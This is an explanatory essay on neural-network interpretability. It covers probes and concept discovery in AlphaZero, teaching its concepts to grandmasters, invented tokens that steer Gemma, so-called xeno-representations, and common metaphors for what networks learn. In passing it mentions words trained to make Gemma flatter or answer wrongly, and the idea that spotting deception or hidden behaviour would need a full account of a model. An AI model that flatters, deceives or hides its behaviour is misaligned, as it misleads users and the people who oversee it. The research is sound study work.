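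The group fitted its probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games. It wrote programs for 116 concepts and took others from the scoring formula of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine with hand-written rules for things like king safety. As a check, it also fitted probes to the raw input and to the untrained network. These probes typically did badly, so AlphaZero's training had made the information readable.

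Probes could detect many of the concepts in the trained network, but for many of these they did poorly until about 32,000 of the million training steps and then improved quickly. The researchers also predicted AlphaZero's estimate of the result from six of Stockfish's scores. Material (the value of each side's pieces) and space began to matter after 2,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility had no detectable effect until after 8,000 steps and became important only from about 32,000. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author of the paper, studied games between successive versions of AlphaZero and described a similar order before he had seen the other results. He found that the version from step 16,000 misjudged material and that the next improvements were mainly in king safety.

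However, AlphaZero's choice of first move narrowed during training, whereas human players' choices have broadened over the centuries. Its preferences also varied between training runs. In two of four runs, the network gave one reply to a standard opening a probability of about 90%, and in the other two it strongly preferred a different reply.

A probe can find only a concept someone has already defined. McGrath's probes mostly stopped improving about halfway through the network, so the later layers may compute things the probes weren't trained to find. When McGrath's group divided the activations into recurring parts without using labels, most of the parts in later layers remained unexplained.

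A probe's errors can suggest what the probed concept leaves out. The probe for Stockfish's total score made some very large errors. In all 12 that favoured White, White could capture Black's queen as part of an exchange. McGrath and colleagues think the network was looking a few moves ahead, which Stockfish does in its search and not in its score.

A probe's good score does not show that the network uses the information. Barez and colleagues warn against inferring too much from the presence of information in a network. In AlphaZero, for example, probes could read Stockfish's "imbalance" score from early layers but not from the last shared layer, and that score had almost no effect on AlphaZero's estimate of the game's result.

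A decline in how accurately a concept can be read from a network is also ambiguous. After 100,000 steps, Stockfish's material score became harder to read from AlphaZero's later layers, perhaps because the network had lost the concept or replaced it with a better one. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found a similar decline across the layers of a chess-playing transformer. Human concepts such as control of the centre were readable with up to 85% accuracy in early layers but only 50% to 65% in deeper ones. They describe the deeper representations as alien, but those layers might represent the chosen move rather than the reasons for it.

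### Searching without a list of concepts

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that nobody had defined. They assumed that AlphaZero prefers one line of play to another because of some concept, and that the concept is a direction in a layer. For each position, they compared the line AlphaZero chose with lines its search had rejected. They then looked for the vector v with the smallest sum of absolute values such that

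v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t.

Here z⁺ₜ is the activation vector after t moves of the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ is the activation vector after t moves of a rejected line. The difference must have a minimum size, because otherwise a vector of zeros would qualify.

Suppose a layer has three neurons, and the chosen line's activations minus the rejected line's are (2, −1, 0) after one move and (2, 1, −1) after two. If the minimum difference is 1, the smallest solution is v = (0.5, 0, 0), whose dot product with each of these vectors is exactly 1. The first neuron is higher in the chosen line at both steps, while the second is higher at one and lower at the other, so its weight in v is zero. For plans that work by preventing something, the group reversed the inequality. It also discarded pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, since the choice between them might be arbitrary.

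To decide where to search, the group fed the network positions from AlphaZero's and grandmasters' games and counted the independent directions each set occupied. In layer 19, AlphaZero's positions occupied 8,269 and the grandmasters' 7,857. This suggested that AlphaZero's play involved something that human play did not. The group also restricted the search to positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, of slightly different strength, chose different moves.

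Most of the resulting vectors were useless, so the group filtered them in two ways. One filter tested whether a concept could be taught, as a useful concept should be. For each vector, the group collected positions that fitted it, trained a student on some of them and tested the student on the rest. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version less than 20% of the time. For comparison, the group also trained the student on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped much less. This filter removed 97.6% of the vectors.

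The other filter was for novelty. The group tried to rebuild each vector from the main directions in human games, then from the same number of main directions in AlphaZero's games. It kept a vector only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error, however many directions were used. This removed 27.1% of the vectors left after the first filter, so about 1.75% of the original vectors would survive both. The novelty filter measures what happens in human games, which is slightly different from what people know. A grandmaster might know an idea but avoid it because it looks bad.

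The method assumes that concepts are directions, which can be a poor approximation. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) found that adding a direction to a language model's activations controlled some behaviours much less reliably than others. He attributes this to the model not representing those behaviours along a single line. Schut and colleagues accept that their search would miss concepts that are not represented along a single line.

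### Teaching four grandmasters

The group then tested whether people could learn the surviving concepts. It recruited four grandmasters who had each won a world championship title. In the first phase, each player chose moves in four positions for each of three or four concepts. In the second, the players studied the same positions with AlphaZero's preferred lines. In the third, they chose moves in new positions for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which positions belonged together. A move counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

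| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 | +6 |

The journal prints the last player's second score as 7 of 15, but 7 of 16 matches both the journal's stated gain of 6 points and the 44% in the group's preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). Together, the players improved from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, equally well on three and worse on two. If practice had no effect, at least eight of those ten changes would be improvements about 5% of the time. The group reports an average gain of 0.85 positions per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but its counts imply a standard error of at least 0.3 if we treat the concepts as independent. The gain is therefore less certain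 than the reported error implies, though it is probably not just luck.

The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. After seeing a dozen strange solutions, a strong player might start looking for strange moves in general. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this but think players at this level already look for such moves. When they taught the student network, they compared training on a concept with training on random positions. They could have made a similar comparison for people by showing some grandmasters AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions before the final test.

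### A bishop that takes the long way round

In one position, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural choice because it brings out a piece and helps control the centre. AlphaZero moved the bishop to g5 instead. Black then attacks it by pushing a pawn to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3. The position is then the same as after the grandmaster's move, with Black to play, except that Black's pawn is on h6, where it leaves the king less well protected.

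The reason for this appears several moves later. Black castles, the players exchange pieces in the centre, and White's queen captures a pawn on d4. Black then moves a knight to g4, which allows a bishop to capture the queen. White takes the knight instead of saving the queen, then captures the bishop after it takes the queen. By the usual count, White has given up 9 points for 6. When players sacrifice a queen, it is usually for an immediate gain, but here White just continues bringing out pieces. According to Schut and colleagues, White stands better if Black's pawn is on h6 and is lost if the pawn is not there.

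In another position for the same concept, AlphaZero made a quiet queen move that prepared to sacrifice a pawn in front of White's own king. The grandmaster called the idea useful but "not natural". The grandmaster's score on this concept rose from zero to two out of four positions.

Every element of these plans is familiar to strong players. The group thinks the novelty is in how AlphaZero combines them, and in how readily it gives up material or exposes its king where people have learned not to. The group describes the concept as exploiting the opponent's weaknesses for long-term and preventive purposes, and admits that this may miss much of it. That description is broad enough to fit many good chess moves. To test it, as with labels for the latents in a feature dictionary, we would need to see whether someone given only the description could recognise new examples. The players never had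 a description, so their scores are evidence that they learned from examples, and the concepts still have no names.

### New words for a model's concepts

Kim, who worked on both AlphaZero studies, argues with Hewitt and Geirhos in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) that we should make up words for such concepts. If researchers call a neuron in a language model a "sentiment" neuron, people will assume that it sorts texts as they would. A new word would remind them that it may sort them differently. They accept that a long enough description might convey any concept, but say that nobody could think or talk easily if they had to describe a house every time they wanted to mention one.

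They also showed how to teach a model a new word. A language model stores a vector for every token in its vocabulary. They added a token and trained only its vector, keeping the rest of the model frozen. Each training example had a prompt containing the new word and two responses, one to make more likely and one to make less likely. The model behaves exactly as before whenever the word is absent.

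They tried this with Google's Gemma. One new word replaced "ensure" in requests for answers of a certain length, such as 600 to 1,000 words. Gemma never met the required length with "ensure", but often did with the new word. They tested a second word, for requesting varied answers, by having Gemma guess a number from 1 to 9. Random guessing would find the right number within ten tries 69% of the time. Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so it had only about a 20% chance even after 100 tries. The new word raised this chance greatly.

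These words taught human concepts to the model. A third was meant to teach people one of the model's concepts. Gemma scored its own answers, and the new word's vector was trained to separate the highest-scoring answers from the lowest. Gemma wrote an effusive tiramisu recipe when asked for one that was extremely "good" in this sense, but refused when asked for one that was extremely not "good", saying that it could not provide unsafe recipes. Gemma often gave refusals its lowest scores, so the word revealed something about its standards. But the effect was small, with average scores of 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5, and people still had to read the answers to work out what the word meant.

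In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for the language model Gemma to represent seven concepts, including flattery, short answers and wrong answers. On average, using a word in the prompt closed 92% of the gap between Gemma's usual answers and the training examples, though the word for long answers closed only 36%. They then asked Gemma what the words meant and tested its explanations by putting them in the prompt in place of the words. Summaries of the explanations closed 83% of the gap.

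An explanation can pass this test and still be inaccurate. The explanation for wrong answers worked better than the word itself, but it was an instruction to reply with things like random words or strings of characters, which are only one kind of wrong answer.

When the group asked Gemma for synonyms of a word that produced one-sentence answers, its list included "lack". Adding "Give me a lack answer" to a question cut Gemma's average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. It also cut the median reply from Gemini-2.5-Flash, a larger Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. Few people would understand "lack" as a request to be brief. The group calls such words machine-only synonyms.

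The two models evidently use "lack" differently from us, but brevity is an ordinary human concept, and the researchers chose all seven concepts themselves. They came closer to a concept foreign to humans when they trained a word for answers to which Gemini would assign a higher probability than to a reference answer. People can define this property but would struggle to recognize it in a text. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with the trained word and 28% of the time with five examples in the prompt.

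### Why studies keep finding familiar concepts

*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) defines a xeno-representation as a distinction that a model represents and uses but for which people have no adequate concept. One of its hypothetical examples is a feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music and a late branch that changes a computer program's result. We might call this "violated expectations", but the model could be using a more precise relation that we have never noticed.

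Pierucci and colleagues begin with a counting argument. Three on/off neurons have eight possible states. If any set of those states counts as a property, there are 2⁸ = 256 possible properties. For 30 neurons, the number of possible properties has more than 300 million digits. No language could briefly describe more than a tiny fraction of them. However, nearly all of these properties are arbitrary, and Pierucci and colleagues accept that the argument cannot show which ones a trained model uses.

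So far, researchers have found almost only familiar concepts in models. Pierucci and colleagues compare this to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of extraterrestrial life in such a large universe, and suspect that the search methods are the cause. Probes need labels from people, and Network Dissection compared neurons with a fixed list of human concepts. Sparse autoencoders need no labels, but researchers usually judge the results by whether people can label them. If 30% of a model's features were xeno-representations (concepts unfamiliar to people) and researchers published only the features they could label, every published feature would look familiar.

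One counter-argument is that language models learn from text that people wrote, and to predict it they have to make many of the distinctions the writers made. Pierucci and colleagues agree that this should produce a large overlap between model and human concepts. AlphaZero strengthens the argument, since it developed many human chess concepts without any human games, presumably because they help to win. But because McGrath and colleagues probed only for human concepts, their results don't show what share of AlphaZero's concepts these were. Human data can also contain useful patterns that no person notices, like the ones image networks find in photographs.

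Cammarata's audits of language models started from neurons rather than from a list of concepts, and they left few neuron poles unexplained. If his labels are accurate, the audits support the view that models mostly use familiar concepts.

A fairer test would select features regardless of their meaning, for example by how much ablating them changes the output. Pierucci and colleagues suggest looking for features that appear reliably across many contexts and have more specific effects than random directions of the same size, but whose labels remain weak or unstable. Researchers could draw 200 features at random from those with reliable effects and check whether people's descriptions predict when each one is active in new text. If every description worked, we could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1.5% of such features cannot be described this way.

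If many descriptions of a feature failed, it would be harder to know why, because it might only be that nobody had thought of the right one. For years, researchers missed the V shape that Cammarata now sees in neuron 4e:55, even though they all knew what a V was.

Schut's experiment suggests a way to separate these cases. Researchers could show people and another network examples that activate a feature and examples that do not, then ask both to sort new ones. If people learned to sort the examples, they could grasp the concept and would lack only a name for it. If the network learned but people still failed after long practice, a xeno-representation would be a more likely explanation. In the chess study, all 13 concepts had been successfully taught to another network, and the grandmasters failed to improve on five. But with only four positions per concept before and after training, the players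 could easily have partly learned those five.

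## What the common comparisons for learned features get right and wrong

Researchers often explain what networks learn by comparing it with something familiar, such as a plant, a computer program or a jigsaw. These comparisons can also affect how they do research. They will look for variables if they think of a network as a program, or run experiments on its parts if they think of it as an animal. Each comparison also leads us to expect certain things inside a network, and we can check these expectations against the networks people have managed to interpret.

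### Plants and bridges

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei credits Chris Olah with the idea that AI systems are "grown more than they are built". A gardener chooses the species, waters it and puts up a trellis. These choices determine roughly where the plant grows but not its exact shape. In his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball contrasts the plant with a bridge, which engineers build.

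If this is right, the same conditions should produce networks that are broadly alike but different in detail. The nine copies of Pythia-70m fit this prediction well, since their residual streams differed by little more than a rotation. The XOR networks fit it less well, because a single training recipe produced two families that solve the task by different methods, a bigger difference than one would expect between two plants of the same species.

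Comparing networks to things that grow also suggests studying them as they train. This helped with the network that adds by rotating around circles, because its method was forming long before its test results improved. People can understand some of what they grow. Hinton's family-tree network learned its own weights, and he could still say what several of its neurons encoded. Nor does building something guarantee understanding it. Ball notes that people knew for a long time that steam engines worked without knowing why, until research on them led to thermodynamics.

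### A program that never had source code

Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022) compares a network to a compiled program, which a computer can run but people find very hard to read. The weights correspond to the program, the architecture to the machine that runs it, and the activations to the machine's memory. A neuron or a direction corresponds to a variable, a place in memory that holds one thing.

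He uses the comparison with software to explain how anyone could understand a system with so many possible inputs. Even if every pixel in Nielsen's digit network had to be either black or white, there would be 2⁷⁸⁴ possible images, or about 10²³⁶. Nobody could test them all, but the network's 23,860 parameters determine its answer to every one. Programmers who reverse engineer somebody else's software face the same problem, and they read the instructions instead of trying every input.

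An instruction such as y = x + 5 means nothing until we know what x and y are. Olah therefore thinks the central task is to divide a network's activations into parts that people can understand separately. He expects this to be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large program, and warns against hoping for a short explanation.

This approach has worked best on the addition network, whose variables are positions on five circles and where researchers could write down the operations that combine them. In other networks, it is much harder to tell where one variable ends and the next begins. Olah suggests that activation functions make features more likely to line up with neurons, much as a processor that works on bytes makes programs more likely to store data in bytes. The residual stream has no activation function of its own to align features this way, and feature dictionaries of different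 sizes divide the same vectors differently.

In the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah points out that software engineers write source code and then compile it, while training produces weights directly from a goal. Someone who reverse engineers software is trying to recover distinctions that a programmer made. A network has no source code to recover, so two different descriptions of it can be equally faithful. Gurnee and colleagues give two such descriptions of how Claude 3.5 Haiku represents line length, one as a single curve and the other as ten features.

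### An organism to experiment on

Lindsey and colleagues called their study of the same model *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Emmanuel Ameisen, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, explains the comparison to biology on O'Reilly's podcast *Generative AI in the Real World*. Researchers look for parts of a model that respond in certain situations, then turn a part off to see whether the model stops doing what they think that part does. He says people would study a mouse this way, but rarely a program.

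Like an organism, a network has many specialised mechanisms that nobody planned, and some of them overlap, such as the two parallel paths that the model used to add 36 and 59. But the comparison understates how much easier networks are to observe. In Persuasion's *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, Bau describes an "embarrassment of data", since he can look at billions of signals in a few minutes, whereas neuroscientists can need five years to look at a handful of neurons.

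In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested whether that much data would be enough. They studied the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Engineers understand this chip completely, so they could check what neuroscience methods found. Another team had photographed the chip through a microscope, worked out how its 3,510 transistors were connected, and written an exact simulation. Jonas and Kording ran three games on the simulation, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated the transistors' switching as if it were the firing of brain cells.

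| Method | What it found | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Group transistors by their connections | Several types | There is only one physical type, though the groups partly match different jobs |
| Remove one transistor at a time | Some that only one game needs | They do simple operations that are not specific to any game |
| Compare activity with the brightness of the last pixel drawn | A few transistors with a strong preference | The five examples shown have no direct connection with brightness |
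| Average the activity in each region | Rhythms like those in brains | The rhythms are by-products |
| Test whether one region's past activity helps predict another's | Several influences between regions | Some are real, but the method linked two independent parts and missed a real influence |
| Summarise all the activity with six components | Components that follow the clock and the read-write signal | Both signals are real, but they explain little about how the chip processes information |

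Removing a transistor made no difference in 1,565 cases, stopped all three games in 1,560, and stopped only one or two games in the remaining 385. Someone who didn't know how the chip works might well call some of those 385 "Donkey Kong transistors".

None of the methods revealed how the chip is organised. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the parts the instruction requires, such as the unit that adds two numbers. That unit is made of smaller adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Electrical engineering students learn all this, but Jonas and Kording could not come close to recovering this organisation from complete data.

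Interpretability researchers should take the result seriously because they use similar methods when they ablate neurons, collect the inputs that activate them most, or fit probes. But Jonas and Kording describe their own use of the methods as naive, and they only simulated the games starting up. They also think that removing transistors would have told them more if the chip had been repeating a single operation. The addition network does repeat a single operation, which may be a large part of why researchers could explain it. Jonas and Kording also remark that the right structure would be fairly easy to test if one had a way of guessing it, and researchers could guess the addition network's structure from the regular rise and fall of its activations.

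*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses examples from neuroscience to show how misleading an ablation can be. When researchers suddenly silence a certain brain region in zebra finches, the birds stop singing normally, but birds with permanent damage to that region recover. The sudden silencing disrupts other regions connected to it. Ablating an attention head in a language model can mislead in the opposite direction, by understating the head's importance, because later parts of the model sometimes compensate for its removal.

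Hu and colleagues therefore recommend stating what operation a part performs and predicting exactly what altering it should change. The last-digit unit in Claude 3.5 Haiku passed a test like this. When researchers replaced it with a unit for different last digits, the answer's last digit changed exactly as expected. This is much better evidence of what the unit does than finding that the model gets worse at arithmetic without it.

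### A larger network, a knot and a tree

Elhage and colleagues suggested that a network in superposition is "noisily simulating" a larger one, in which every feature has its own neuron and few neurons are active at a time. The Astral Codex Ten post *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* popularised this as the idea that every AI contains a bigger AI.

If there is a particular larger network, researchers should find the same one each time. They do in the best toy examples, where the experimenters chose the features. In real language models, many common latents reappear when researchers train a dictionary again, which counts in favour of the idea. But many rarer latents don't, and researchers have not found a dictionary size at which features stop splitting. Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear" how far their results apply to real networks.

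Researchers can also try to train the larger, sparser network directly. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* describes models similar to GPT-2 in which nearly all the weights must be zero, so each neuron has only a few dozen connections. Such a model may be easier to interpret, but interpreting it doesn't tell us what an ordinary model contains.

Cammarata describes superposition as a knot. In this comparison, the network could have combined its features in many ways that work almost equally well, so we learn almost nothing from which features share a neuron and have to untangle them before studying anything. He prefers to think of a neuron as a tree, with each branch related to the one it grew from.

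The knot and tree comparisons lead us to expect different things to share a neuron. A knot works best when the things that share a neuron rarely occur together, because then they rarely interfere. On a tree, neighbouring branches should be related, and related things often occur together. Texts that contain "diy" are probably more likely than other texts to contain "do it yourself", so if avoiding interference were all that mattered, the network would have kept the two apart. Cats and cars are a less useful example because they rarely appear in the same photograph but have a similar shape. Researchers could test this on thousands of neurons by counting how often the things that activate each one appear in the same text or image.

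A count like this would also guard against inventing branches. Ball imagines a neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships and insulin, all of which come from Italy. But Italy produces so many things that the label would fit many random lists. To test it, I would want to know whether the neuron also responds to German sports cars.

### Dark matter and a glass box

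In a note published by Anthropic in July 2024, Olah suggested that most of the features in a language model might be like dark matter, which astronomers infer from its effects without seeing it. A dictionary with 13 million features included some for San Francisco neighbourhoods, but Claude could also answer questions about the city's small coffee shops and street intersections. If a neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, a complete dictionary would need at least a hundred times as many features. Olah compares the dictionary to a telescope that shows only the brightest stars. The faintest features may stay out of reach unless someone finds a far more efficient method.

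The London boroughs missing from Sonnet's dictionaries fit this picture. However, the estimate assumes that each coffee shop has its own feature. A model could instead identify a shop by combining more general features, as Sonnet can with New York City. Information about the shop would then be stored in the weights that respond to the combination, where a better telescope for features would not find it.

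*Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* examines "dark matter," the part of activation vectors that autoencoders fail to reconstruct. Larger dictionaries mostly had high error on the same passages as smaller ones. If the dark matter consisted only of rare features, I would expect a larger dictionary to reduce the error on passages that contain the features it adds. A simple linear formula applied to the original activation vector also predicted about half of the error and over 90% of its size. Some of the dark matter therefore seems more regular than a large collection of unrelated rare features would be.

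Thomas Fel, who studied vision models at Harvard's Kempner Institute, dislikes the usual description of a network as a black box. In Harvard's *'A beautiful puzzle'*, he calls it a glass box because researchers can see all the weights and activations but don't yet know what they mean. The comparison of features to dark matter is compatible with this, since people infer the features from those visible numbers.

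If networks are glass boxes, better ideas should help more than better access. The microprocessor experiment supports this, as do the years researchers spent looking at neuron 4e:55 before anyone suggested a V shape. But only people who have the weights can look inside, so outsiders can't inspect Claude 3 Sonnet. Even with the weights, researchers see a neuron's activation only on inputs someone has tried.

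### Different kinds of alien

Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* that repeating a simple optimisation step with enormous computing power produces a system whose overall behaviour nobody can fully describe. Neel Nanda has used a similar comparison, and a section of The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability* calls the field "alien neuroscience". Olah makes a different point in *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*. He says that if an alien organism landed on Earth and could do what these networks do, biologists would fight each other for the right to study it. He is explaining why networks deserve attention, which doesn't require their concepts to be strange.

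Pierucci and colleagues distinguish several meanings of "alien." A system might have an unfamiliar mixture of abilities, or goals that differ from ours. It might produce ideas that people were unlikely to think of but can understand once they see them. Or it might use concepts that people cannot grasp at all.

Few people would think to add numbers by rotating around circles, but anyone who remembers some trigonometry can follow the method. AlphaZero's roundabout bishop move is also unexpected but understandable. The faint patterns that image networks use are stranger, because people can measure them but can't see them. None of these is clearly a concept beyond human understanding, and the same networks also represent many familiar things, such as king safety and the Golden Gate Bridge. So far, networks' methods seem stranger than their concepts.

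### A jigsaw that gets easier

Cammarata compares interpreting a network to solving a crossword or a jigsaw, which implies that the work gets easier as more of it is done. According to thezvi, he argues that understanding a whole network may even be easier than picking out one concept, such as deception. Deceptive behaviour probably depends on smaller parts that nobody would know to look for, though "deception" is a reasonable place to start. He also expects large models to be easier to interpret in one respect, because their neurons respond to more specific things.

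Researchers could test this by labelling neurons in a random order. The later labels should take less time, or predict activations better, than the earlier ones. There is some reason to expect this, because tracing a neuron's weights helps only when researchers already understand the neurons it connects to.

In a crossword, one wrong answer can lead to others, and the same may have happened with InceptionV1. If Cammarata is right, researchers mistook pose neurons for dog neurons, which made a car's path through them look like superposition. The jigsaw comparison has a different problem, because a jigsaw has only one solution. In small addition networks, the same circles were part of two different methods, the Clock and the Pizza, so finding the circles didn't show which method a network used.

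### Whether a trained network has a short explanation

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, doubt that a finished explanation of a network would be something one can take in at a glance, like a finished jigsaw. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students can understand that code. But the trained network has millions of weights, and nobody the two researchers knew felt that they understood it.

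Lillicrap and Kording think this is because some tasks require a lot of information. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player can avoid losing by following three rules. Nobody knows a short way to judge a position in Go. They estimate that Go has about 10¹⁶⁰⁰ reasonably likely games, so a fact that ruled out half of them would still leave 5 × 10¹⁵⁹⁹. They also think that any short list of rules for good play would generally leave out others that would improve play a lot.

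Recognising objects is more like Go. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song is about red ones. These facts don't follow from a general principle, so a person or a network has to store them. When Lillicrap and Kording wrote their paper, researchers could not readily shrink image networks below about 100,000 parameters, and even the shrunken networks were not readable.

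Some neuroscientists hope to describe the brain at a middle level, as physicists describe a gas by its temperature and pressure without tracking individual atoms. Lillicrap and Kording reply that this works for a gas because its atoms are interchangeable, whereas each brain cell may be different. They expect the same difficulty with artificial networks and recommend explaining both brains and networks by how they learn. But they accept that someone may find a compact description of a trained network, or prove that there isn't one.

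The training recipe is short only if we leave out the data. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) asks whether an explanation of vision would have to include all of ImageNet. Even Nielsen's 74-line program needs 50,000 images, which contain 39.2 million pixel values, about 1,600 times the number of weights the program produces. Lillicrap and Kording acknowledge this and divide their explanation into compact principles and data that nobody can compress.

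A training recipe can also leave open what people want to know, such as which solution a network learned. The same recipe produced six different solutions to XOR, and nobody could have found the addition network's five frequencies by reading its training code.

The addition network also shows that a network can sometimes be described briefly. It gives the answers for 12,769 pairs of numbers, and five frequencies and a few formulas account for nearly all of what it does. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), networks that suddenly start to generalise usually become simpler at the same time, as if they had replaced a list of memorised examples with something more compact. But modular addition itself has a short rule, and a network trained on a task without one may not have such a short description.

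In language models, the scheme that binds words to their roles in a sentence can be written in one line, but it needs a separate vector for every word. The mechanism for placing line breaks is also fairly compact, but it needs the length of each word. Lillicrap and Kording's division into principles and data therefore seems to apply inside trained networks too, where some of the principles are ones that nobody wrote into the training code.

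A long explanation might also be good enough. Lillicrap and Kording think that, at least so far, people need a compact description to understand something meaningfully. Olah's comparison with software suggests otherwise, since people eventually understand operating systems, which have no short description either. If Cammarata's figures are right, a full account of Qwen3-32B would have more than three million entries, most of them readable. A small part of such an account could help explain how the model chooses between "is" and "are", but ruling out hidden behaviour would require all of it.

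Lillicrap and Kording also say that a really useful explanation would let people write a powerful network without training it. Olah and colleagues did this on a very small scale in 2020, when they set the weights of InceptionV1's curve detectors by hand.
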